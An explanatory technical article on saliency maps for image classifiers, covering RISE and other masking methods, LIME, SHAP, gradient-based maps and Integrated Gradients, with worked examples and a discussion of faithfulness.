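# Saliency maps for image classifiers: how they work, how reliable they are, and how they compare with methods that read internal representations

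## What a saliency map is and what it claims

A saliency map is an array of numbers the same size as an image. Each number represents how important one pixel or region is to a single output of a computer model. Software usually displays the array as a heat map over the image, with red for the most important pixels. It is also called an attribution map or importance map. People mainly use saliency maps to examine image classifiers, which are programs that assign a photograph to a class such as "sheep" or "goldfish". A modern classifier contains millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it made a decision by reading them directly.

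The term has an older meaning in vision science, where a saliency map marks the parts of a scene that draw a person's eyes, and researchers check it against recordings of gaze. *What Catches the Eye?* (2018) examines neural networks that learn to predict such maps and rates their internal units by how well each one predicts where people look. A classifier's saliency map does not involve a viewer. *Diptychs of human and machine perceptions* (2020) compares human and machine perception of the same pictures. Human attention goes to faces, especially eyes, whereas the network missed the perspective lines in one picture and the cucumber blossoms in its foreground. The paper cautions that some of the mismatches probably stem from how researchers define saliency for a network, not from a difference between networks and people.

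### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values and computes one number for each class, called the class score. It does this in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A two-layer network computes f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where x is the image, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants and φ is the non-linear function. Real networks repeat this step many times. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of example images.

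In a convolutional network, the weights form small filters. The network slides each filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position with the same weights, producing a grid of numbers called a feature map. In an example from Stanford University's course notes, a small network takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Twelve filters produce twelve feature maps of 32 by 32, and a pooling layer shrinks each map to 16 by 16. A final layer, in which every unit connects to every number in the shrunken maps, computes ten class scores.

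A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector that also encodes the patch's position. In every layer, an operation called attention adds to each patch's vector a weighted mix of all the patches' vectors, with weights that depend on the image. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes the class scores from one summary vector. A transformer can combine information from opposite corners of the image in its first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to relate distant parts because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

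An activation is the value that a unit inside the network takes for a given input. Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every image. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes one feature map in the middle of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, that responds to the eyes of animals and another that responds mostly to the background. All the activations of a layer, written as one vector, make up the layer's representation of the image. In the Stanford example, the twelve 16-by-16 maps form a vector of 3,072 numbers.

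A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while explaining a single decision uses the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) motivate this use with a linear classifier, S(I) = w·I + b, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels of image I, plus a constant. The size of each weight in w is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but the same formula holds approximately for images close to a given image I₀ if w is the gradient of S at I₀. The approximation covers small changes to the pixels, but not large ones such as removing a whole sheep from a photograph.

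Many classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of "cow" then rises whenever the scores of other classes fall, even if the cow score does not change. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used the unconverted scores when they generated images to typify a class. Maps of the probability and the score can therefore differ for the same image and class.

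### The black sheep

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced a method that hides random parts of an image, records the class score each time and builds a map from the results. In the paper's opening example, a ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, gave a photograph of several sheep a score of 26% for "sheep" and 17% for "cow". The map for "sheep" highlights the white sheep, while the map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. The same network gave a photograph of two birds a score of 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person", and the map showed most of the evidence for "person" on the bird on the left. These two scores add up to more than 100%, so the network must score each class separately instead of dividing one total among them.

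The cow map highlights one animal, which is evidence against the idea that the network classified the image as a cow because of the grass. That explanation was plausible because cows in training photographs so often stand on grass. The map also gives someone who wants to fix the error a place to start.

Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the black sheep raises the cow score because the training data may contain too few black sheep, but they report no test of this. Their explanation also assumes that colour is the cue, which the map cannot establish. The highlighted pixels contain the dark coat, the outline and the texture of the fleece, and a mask that hides the animal removes all three together.

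Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested the well-known hypothesis that convolutional networks lean towards texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they suppressed shape, texture and colour in images and compared the effects on people and networks. The convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, though newer architectures and training methods reduced that reliance substantially. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. These results give a mild reason to doubt the black-coat explanation for a ResNet50 trained on everyday photographs, but an average over many images cannot show what happened with one sheep. A direct test would repaint the black sheep white, leave its outline alone and check whether the 17% falls.

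Later authors treat this gap as a basic limit of saliency maps. *CE-FAM* (2025) notes that the maps highlight regions and leave the user to interpret the pixels. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *ConEx* and combine maps with concept directions, which are directions in a layer's activation space meant to represent a property that people can name.

### Dependence, relevance and computation

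People can interpret the cow map in quite different ways. The most modest interpretation is that the output depends on the highlighted region, so changing the black sheep will change the cow score. Another is that the map marks what a human would find relevant, the part of the photograph that most resembles a cow. The most ambitious is that the map shows how the network arrived at 17%, for instance by detecting a dark coat and four legs and counting both as evidence for a cow.

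Each belief needs its own evidence. An experimenter can test dependence by altering the region and measuring the score. However, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that removing part of an input also introduces disturbances of its own, and it is hard to tell whether the removal or the disturbances moved the score. The natural way to test relevance to a person is to compare the map with regions that people have drawn, but this comparison can mislead badly about dependence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a map that correctly highlights the road is marked down for not matching the box that a person drew around the car.

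Computation is the hardest of the three to establish from a map. Two networks can give identical scores on every possible image but compute them through different internal steps. RISE uses only inputs and outputs, so with the same masks it produces the same map for both. Much of the theory of attribution treats this as a merit. Wang and colleagues list implementation invariance, the principle that functionally equivalent models should receive the same attributions, among the widely accepted requirements. A method that meets this requirement cannot distinguish between networks that produce the same scores through different internal steps.

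Some of the standard terms for judging explanations come from research on language. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility therefore belongs with relevance to a person. The word "reasoning" suggests that faithfulness is about computation, but the tests the paper surveys for heat maps measure dependence, because they erase the parts marked as important and check whether the decision changes. In the broad sense, faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model depends on or computes, and a map can do well on dependence while revealing little about computation.

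An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the model's reasoning at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So neither human approval nor improved human performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. To show what is at stake, they describe a judge who sees a prediction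 that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

One number per pixel may also not be able to give a faithful explanation at all. Jacovi and Goldberg trace heat-map explanations to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which they decline to endorse. If a dark coat counts towards "cow" only when the outline of a large animal is also present, a single value for each pixel cannot express that condition. The values are also not unique. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size in the RISE experiments, has 50,176 pixels and one cow score to explain, so even if the importance values must add up to that score, infinitely many maps are possible. Wang and colleagues concede that "importance" itself has no rigorous mathematical definition.

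Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs, which makes a strict verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" uninformative. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. That seems the right standard for saliency maps too, but it still requires a way to measure how faithful a map is. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers must use indirect measures that make different assumptions.

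### Every map answers a particular question

A faithful map can still mislead a person who has a different question in mind. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) classify the possible questions by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is pointwise if the question concerns one outcome alone ("Why husky?") and contrastive if it names an alternative ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Granularity is the level of detail, either a single class such as husky or a group such as dog. For a photograph of a sports car, the scheme gives these questions, each with a different quantity to explain.

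| Question | What the map has to account for |
|---|---|
| Why sports car? | The probability of "sports car" |
| Why sports car and not convertible? | The gap between those two probabilities |
| Why sports car and not other cars? | The gap between "sports car" and the rest of the car classes |
| Why car? | The average probability over the car classes |
| Why car and not truck? | The gap between the averages for cars and for trucks |

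For a ResNet50, Elisha and colleagues produced a separate map for each of the three questions that begin with "Why sports car". Most methods produce a map only for the pointwise question, and the usual tests evaluate only that map. They hide the highlighted pixels and measure how far the probability of the predicted class drops. A map that highlights the wheels and windscreen can pass such a test, even though a convertible has them too.

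Their example is a map that highlights the texture of a husky's fur. The map helps to explain why the network chose husky over shih-tzu, but is irrelevant to why it chose dog over cat. The taxonomy does clear up that confusion. However, a map can only highlight the pixels where the fur is, and the reader adds the idea that their texture is what matters, just as the reader did with colour in the black sheep example. Asking a contrastive question does not remove this difficulty.

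The cow map in the RISE example is pointwise, meaning that it explains the cow score alone. Someone puzzled by the error more likely wants to know why the classifier chose cow over sheep, and RISE makes that map easy to obtain. RISE values are averages of class scores, so subtracting the sheep map from the cow map gives the map for the difference between the two scores, provided that both maps come from the same masks and have not been rescaled for display. Any feature that raises both scores equally, such as four legs, would cancel out. The white sheep would receive the lowest values, and what remained on the black sheep would be the evidence that favours cow over sheep.

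## RISE and other maps made by hiding parts of the image

RISE rests on one idea: a pixel is important to a class if the class score tends to be high whenever that pixel is visible. To make this exact, Petsiuk and colleagues write I for the image, f for the function that returns the class score, and M for a random mask that keeps some pixels (value 1) and blacks out the others (value 0). The importance of a pixel λ is then

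S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ].

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel. E is the average over random masks, and the condition after the bar limits that average to masks that leave λ visible.

The average covers every possible mask, which is far too many to run. A short derivation turns it into something that a random sample can estimate. By the definition of conditional probability,

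S(λ) = (1 / P[M(λ) = 1]) × Σ f(I ⊙ m) × P[M = m and M(λ) = 1],

where the sum runs over every mask m. The last probability is zero for a mask that hides λ, and simply P[M = m] for a mask that shows it. Multiplying P[M = m] by m(λ), which is 0 or 1, covers both cases. P[M(λ) = 1] also equals the mean of M(λ), because M(λ) only takes the values 0 and 1. So

S(λ) = (1 / E[M(λ)]) × Σ f(I ⊙ m) × m(λ) × P[M = m].

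The sum is now an ordinary average over all masks, and a random sample gives an estimate of any ordinary average. This is the Monte Carlo method. RISE draws N masks, runs the classifier on each masked image and computes

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ).

RISE multiplies each mask by the score that the masked image received, adds up the results and divides the sum by N times the average mask value. The same runs can be used for every pixel, and for every class if the software stores all the class scores. The runs are independent, so they can be done at the same time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of such methods, calls this property "embarrassingly parallel".

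### How RISE makes its masks

Hiding each pixel independently at random would give an image of 224 by 224 pixels 2^50,176 possible masks, and any sample small enough to compute would estimate the average poorly. Scattered black pixels can also change a network's score sharply, since networks sometimes react strongly to slight changes in pixel values. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore build coarse, smooth masks in three steps.

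1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise to 0. This leaves 2^49 grids, about 560 trillion. Nobody can run them all either, but the sample now has to pin down the values of 49 cells instead of 50,176 pixels.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends each cell gradually into its neighbours. Each cell becomes 32 pixels wide. The blending keeps sharp artificial edges out of the masked image and makes the final map smooth.
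3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels, shifted at random by up to 32 pixels in each direction. The cell borders then fall in different places from mask to mask, so that the map does not inherit one fixed grid.

With interpolation, a pixel can be partly visible, for example at 40% of its brightness. The formula in the definition still works, but it now computes a weighted average in which each masked image counts in proportion to the fraction of the pixel's brightness it keeps.

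Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment, using 4,000 for VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and 8,000 for ResNet50. Each mask requires one run of the classifier. In the same paper, the sliding-window method takes 441 runs with a 64-pixel window that moves 8 pixels at a time, and LIME used 1,000. RISE took more runs than either method but scored better on the paper's benchmarks.

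### A three-cell example

Suppose an image has three cells, A, B and C, and the mask shows each with probability 1/2. The class score is 0.8 if A and B are both visible and 0.2 otherwise, so C has no effect on it.

When A is visible, B is visible half the time, so the average score is (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5, and the same holds for B. When C is visible, A and B are both visible a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. RISE therefore gives C a value of 0.35 rather than zero, even though C is irrelevant.

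| Cell | Average score when visible (RISE) | Average score when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

In *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) proposed the difference in the last column as a correction to RISE. They found that values ran from 0.016 to 0.023 in one RISE map and from 0.375 to 0.550 in another, which leaves no sensible threshold for calling a pixel irrelevant. After the subtraction, a pixel's value is positive if showing it raises the score on average and negative if showing it lowers the score.

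The correction costs no extra runs and, perhaps surprisingly, does not alter the picture. If p is the probability that a cell is visible, the overall average score is p times the "visible" average plus 1 − p times the "hidden" average. Rearranging gives

difference = (RISE value − overall average score) / (1 − p).

In the example, (0.5 − 0.35) / 0.5 = 0.3. The calculation subtracts the same constant from every pixel's value and scales the results by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels doesn't change. A heat map colored from the lowest value to the highest will look identical, but the values now have a meaningful zero point. Without it, the red areas might reflect a score that changed by half or by less than a percentage point, as in the map that ran from 0.016 to 0.023.

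The zero for cell C also depends on the mask hiding C independently of A and B. Neighbouring pixels in a real RISE mask go dark together, so a patch of grass beside the sheep's leg will be assigned some of the leg's importance even if the network ignores grass.

Hatakeyama and colleagues later hid regions with patches of several colours instead of black alone, and made one map per colour. For a stop sign, the maps showed that the red around the rim contributed strongly to the classification. If white patches on the black sheep lowered the cow score much more than black ones did, that would suggest the classifier was using the dark coat as a cue.

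### Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and learned masks

The oldest method related to RISE is sliding-window occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014. It covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. In the three-cell example, covering either A or B alone lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2, so each gets 0.6. Covering C doesn't change the score, so C gets 0. The values add up to 1.2, twice the total effect of 0.6, because A and B each get full credit for an effect that needs both.

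LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, first cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours. It hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the scores:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fitted weights are the map. In the three-cell example, an ordinary least-squares fit to all eight masks gives weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0, the same as the corrected RISE map. Unlike ordinary least squares, LIME counts masks close to the full image more heavily and favours solutions with few non-zero weights.

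The fit does not capture that A and B work only together. It predicts 0.65 for the full image, instead of the true 0.8, and 0.35 for A alone, instead of the true 0.2. A heat map of the weights does not show these errors. Researchers also criticize the superpixels on more practical grounds. Hatakeyama and colleagues note that explanations from LIME and SHAP change with how the software divides the image, and Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's weaker maps to the superpixels.

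SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Write v(S) for the score when only the cells in the set S are visible, and n for the number of cells. The Shapley value of cell i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with i added) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The formula is easier to grasp as a procedure: uncover the cells one by one in random order, credit each cell with the change in score at the moment it appears, and average over all orders. Whatever the order, the changes add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the fully hidden one. Shapley values therefore have the property called completeness.

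*SALVAGE* (Naouar, Raum and colleagues, 2025) uses a rearrangement of this formula that is very close to RISE. Like the corrected RISE map, the Shapley value is a weighted average of the score with the cell visible minus a weighted average with the cell hidden, and only the weights differ. With p = 1/2, RISE weights every set of cells equally, and since most sets contain about half the cells, most of the weight falls on half-hidden images. Shapley weights give every set size the same total weight, so nearly complete and nearly empty images count as much as half-hidden ones.

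For the example with A and B, both methods give 0.3, 0.3 and 0. They differ if the score is 0.8 only when all three cells are visible. The corrected RISE map then gives each cell 0.15, for a total of 0.45, while the Shapley values are 0.2 each and add up to the full 0.6. Exact Shapley values take more computation because they need the score of every possible set. KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, samples masks and fits a linear model to the scores by weighted least squares.

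Fong and Vedaldi took a different route in 2017. They search for the one mask that does the most damage while hiding as little as possible. If z measures how strongly the mask hides each pixel, from 0 to 1, the search minimises

f(image hidden by z) + λ × (sum of z) + μ × TV(z).

The first term is the class score, the second penalises hiding a large area, and TV, the total variation, penalises ragged masks. The constants λ and μ set the balance between the terms (this λ is unrelated to the pixel λ above). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that results were sensitive to λ, and that a follow-up called Extremal Perturbations fixed the area in advance and looked for the best mask of that size. Both methods search by gradient descent, so unlike RISE, LIME and occlusion, they need access to the network's weights.

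| Method | What it hides | How it combines the scores | Result for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One square at a time | Drop from the full image's score | 0.6, 0.6, 0 |
| RISE | Random half of a coarse grid | Average score when visible | 0.5, 0.5, 0.35 |
| RISE, corrected | The same | Visible average minus hidden average | 0.3, 0.3, 0 |
| LIME (equal weights) | Random sets of superpixels | Weights of a linear fit | 0.3, 0.3, 0 |
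| Shapley values | Sets of every size | Average change when a cell appears | 0.3, 0.3, 0 |
| Learned mask | As little as possible | Search for the most damaging mask | Hides A or B, not both |

In the last row, hiding A is enough to lower the score to 0.2, and hiding B as well would only add to the penalty. The optimiser therefore hides only one of the two, and someone who took the result for a full list of what matters would miss the other.

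### Object detectors and vision transformers

RISE works with any model that returns a single number. Petsiuk and colleagues ran it on a captioning model, using the probability of the next word as the score, and got separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one street scene.

RISE is harder to apply to object detectors, because they return a long list of boxes, each with a position and a set of class probabilities, and the list changes whenever a mask changes the image. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, introduces D-RISE, which reduces the list to one number. To explain a box, D-RISE compares it with every box the detector proposes for the masked image. The similarity is the product of three factors: the overlap between the two boxes (the area they share divided by the area they cover together), how closely their class probabilities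 match, and the detector's confidence that the new box contains an object. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the similarity is 0.36. The highest similarity becomes the mask's weight, and the rest proceeds as in RISE.

The person using D-RISE chooses the box, so the method can make a map even for an object that the detector missed. Its maps also showed that detectors use a good deal of evidence outside the boxes, such as ski poles to find skis and a tap to find a sink. For a laptop, the Apple logo mattered more than most of the machine. With 5,000 masks, one image took about 70 seconds with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics card. The same runs are used for all the objects in an image. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a review of the field, still discusses D-RISE among the notable methods, alongside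 newer ones such as BODEM and D-CLOSE.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner way to hide parts of an image. They accept a list of patch vectors of any length, so patches can be left out instead of being blacked out or blurred. Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, remove half of the 196 vectors after the network has added their positions and before the first attention layer. Their method, TIS, builds its masks from the network's activations rather than drawing them at random. It collects the activations from all layers, groups them into 1,024 clusters and turns each cluster into a mask that keeps the 98 patches with the highest values. It then adds up the masks, weighted by their scores, and divides each patch's total by the number of masks that kept it.

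TIS can't be used on a black-box model, because it needs access to the network's internals, both to build its masks from activations and to drop patches. Its map also has only one value per patch and is then enlarged to the size of the image.

### Sampling noise, object size and cost

Two RISE runs with different random masks give different maps. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool that explains weather-forecasting models, is one of the few sources to measure this variation directly. The average correlation between maps from independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. This fits the theory well, since a correlation of 0.06 at 32 masks implies about 0.67 at 1,024 if sampling noise is the only difference between runs. The same calculation gives roughly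 0.89 at 4,000 masks and 0.94 at 8,000. The tests covered only nine cases, and photographs may behave differently, but the result suggests that RISE's usual settings are reasonable and that a few hundred masks are too few.

Some of the noise is avoidable, because RISE divides each pixel's total score by the expected number of times the pixel is visible rather than the actual number. If a classifier gives 0.8 whatever the mask, the correct map is flat. But with 4,000 on-off masks, each cell is visible about 2,000 times, give or take 32, so the estimates scatter around 0.8 by about 0.013. Dividing by the actual count, as TIS does, removes this scatter.

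Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are sometimes noisy, especially when an image contains objects of varying sizes. Much of this is due to the grid. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, so masking a bird 10 pixels across also hides its surroundings, and the map spreads the bird's importance over them. A finer grid would isolate the bird, but the importance of more cells would have to be estimated. The D-RISE paper used 16 by 16 grids for most of its images and 30 by 30 for some, and reports that the finer maps had more speckles because they needed more masks.

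Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat this trade-off as a communication problem. Each run of the classifier conveys at most C bits of information about the explanation. If only k of d regions matter, identifying them reliably takes more than (k / C) × log₂(d / k) runs. If every region has its own value to estimate, the number of runs must grow at least in proportion to d. These limits apply to any algorithm. In a simulation with 300 runs, they tried to recover the location of a face while dividing the image into more and more superpixels. The recovered map matched the true one well with few superpixels, but deteriorated sharply as their number approached 150 and was nearly worthless around 300.

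The "classifier" in that simulation just summed the brightness inside the face region and added random noise. It was linear, which makes the task easier than it would be with a real network, and the noise was artificial, so the thresholds of 150 and 300 should not be taken as rules for practice. Still, having a value for every pixel does not give a map pixel-level detail. By this standard, RISE's 49 cells are modest for 4,000 runs, and its shifts and blending make the map look more detailed than it is.

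RISE still takes a lot of computation despite faster hardware, because the images and models have grown too. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, name the thousands of runs per slide as a main practical obstacle to using RISE on tissue scans, which can contain billions of pixels. They also explain that people accept this because masking works on a commercial product whose maker does not release the weights. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses 4,000 masks, on an 8 by 8 grid, and treats RISE as a neutral control. If a method that reads the network's internals beats RISE, the paper attributes the advantage to the method's fit with the architecture. That conclusion is premature, since RISE might also lose because of its own noise or its coarse grid.

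Some newer methods use the runs more efficiently. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes a successor to RISE that needs fewer masks because it replaces the plain average with a statistical measure of dependence between mask and score. Englebert and colleagues got good results from TIS with 128 to 1,024 masks and saw little gain from using more.

Naouar and colleagues instead move most of the computation to a training phase. Their method, Salvage, trains a second network to predict how the classifier will respond to masked images, and this network then produces Shapley values for a new image immediately. Salvage also chooses its training masks using its current importance estimates, because random masks tended to produce too many images with a high score or too many with a low one. Naouar and colleagues report better results than a range of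 other methods on four datasets, and describe RISE's maps as highly noisy despite solid scores. But training took about 18,000 steps with 32 masks per image, or tens of millions of masked images. That is enough for several thousand RISE maps, so Salvage saves computation only for someone who needs to explain a great many decisions by one classifier. The explanations are themselves predictions, and Naouar and colleagues concede that they are not guaranteed to match the classifier, particularly on images of a new kind.

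### Unfamiliar images and redundant evidence

Using more masks cannot remove the distortions caused by hiding part of an image. A photograph with half its area blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, and Englebert and colleagues describe one way this can mislead. The filler may resemble another class and raise that class's score, which lowers the softmax probability of the class under study. This drop would appear in the map as lost evidence for the class under study.

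The choice of filler is easy to overlook. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that software that applies the mask after preprocessing fills the hidden areas with whatever colour the preprocessing maps to zero. For many networks that is the average colour of the training images, a dull grey rather than black. In medical images even a neutral filler can look bizarre. Innani and colleagues warn that blacking out a patch on a tissue slide creates a structure that no tissue has, which distorts the map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, compares filling patches with black or white values far outside the range of any scan in its test set, filling them with each scan's own minimum value, and suppressing them inside the transformer's attention, which needs no filler.

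One remedy is to fill the hidden regions with something realistic. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) replaces LIME's blank superpixels with photorealistic content from an image-filling model. The variant that also covered a 3-pixel margin around each superpixel did best on most statistics. However, the measure gives higher scores to maps that concentrate importance in a small rectangle, and such maps are not necessarily faithful. An earlier version of the same idea had only equalled plain LIME on this measure. Realistic filling also measures the effect of replacing content rather than hiding it. If the image-filling model paints a new sheep where the black one stood, the classifier's score may hardly change, and the map will show the sheep as unimportant.

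Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked images, as Naouar and colleagues did by fine-tuning theirs for 50 epochs (full passes through the training data). The scores for masked images are then more meaningful, but they come from the fine-tuned network, and someone explaining a classifier already in use may not be free to retrain it. Dropping patches, as TIS does, removes the filler, but the networks in those experiments were trained on complete images, so an input with half its patches missing is also unlike their training data.

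Redundant evidence causes a different kind of error. If either A or B is enough for a score of 0.8 in the three-cell example, sliding-window occlusion gives all three cells zero, because covering any one cell leaves A or B visible. RISE does better. Many of its masks hide one of these two cells, and the score then depends on whether the other is visible. The corrected map is again 0.3, 0.3 and 0, the same as for a classifier that needs both cells. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) similarly argue in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the single best mask is likely to show only one important region, whereas RISE's average over masks is likely to capture all of them.

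Averaging also gives low values to cells that can substitute for one another. If any one of five cells is enough, a cell matters only when the other four are hidden, which happens in about one mask out of 16. Its corrected RISE value falls to 0.6 / 16, or about 0.04, while its Shapley value is 0.6 / 5 = 0.12. With 4,000 on-off masks, the standard RISE formula has a random error of about 0.025 on this scale, so the five cells that determine the whole decision would barely stand out from the background. Dividing by the actual counts would cut the error to about 0.003 and make them visible. This problem is most likely with large objects that have many distinctive parts, since a classifier can often recognise an elephant from just the trunk, an ear or a leg.

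## Maps made from gradients and feature maps

RISE uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, and it needs thousands of runs to explain one image. Anyone who has the network's weights can make a map with far less computation, because a single backward pass gives the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel. Most of the methods in this family were first developed to fix some fault in that gradient.

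### Plain gradients and saturation

Simonyan and colleagues take the gradient of the class score for each of a pixel's three colour values, drop the signs and keep the largest:

M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S / ∂x(i, j, c)|.

Here S is the class score and c runs over red, green and blue. A pixel gets a high value if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more, while brightening a dark ball on a light background makes it stand out less. The gradients have opposite signs even though both photographs show a ball, which is a good reason to drop the signs.

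The trouble is that a score can depend heavily on a pixel and still be flat around the present image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

A plain gradient map can miss an important input, a fault called saturation. Suppose a model's only input is x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the map gives x no importance, even though raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

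Redundant evidence also causes saturation. Suppose that either cell A or cell B in the three-cell image is enough for a high score: S = 0.2 + 0.6(a + b − ab), where a and b are the cells' brightness from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to a is 0.6(1 − b), which is 0 when B is fully visible, and the same holds for b when A is fully visible. When both cells are fully visible, the gradient map is therefore blank, even though the score is 0.8.

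Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives a map called gradient × input. In a linear model, wᵢxᵢ is exactly what pixel i adds to the score. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just a Black Box* that in a deep network, the product is a first-order estimate of how far the score would fall if the pixel went to zero. These maps look much sharper than plain gradient maps, but some of the sharpness comes from the photograph, since a black-and-white edge in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. Smilkov and colleagues add that a pixel with the value 0 can never show up. If the software encodes black as 0, a completely black coat on the black sheep gets no importance for "cow", however the network uses it.

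Gradient × input does not fix saturation, because multiplying the input by a zero gradient still gives zero. Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrated this with a network they trained to detect DNA sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG, so they knew which patterns a map should highlight. In the sequence they display, gradient × input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, so a unit can receive credit even where its gradient is zero.

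### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along the whole way from a baseline to the image. With a black baseline x̄, the path runs through ever brighter versions of the photograph:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

F is the class score, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The integral is the average gradient along the path. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path (x from 0 to 1) and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the change in x, 2 − 0, gives x an attribution of 1, which is the entire change in output.

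That agreement is no accident. On each small step along the path, the score changes by the sum over all pixels of the gradient times the pixel's change. Adding up the steps gives

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x̄).

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output on the image minus its output on the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and comparing the total with this difference checks the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the difference, and they advise adding steps if it is further off.

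For a linear model F(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere on the path, so Integrated Gradients gives (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × wᵢ. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives half this amount because its integral mistakenly includes an extra α. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in score, but with the factor 1/2 they would sum to only half of it. The paper's conclusion for linear models still holds, since halving every value leaves the picture the same.

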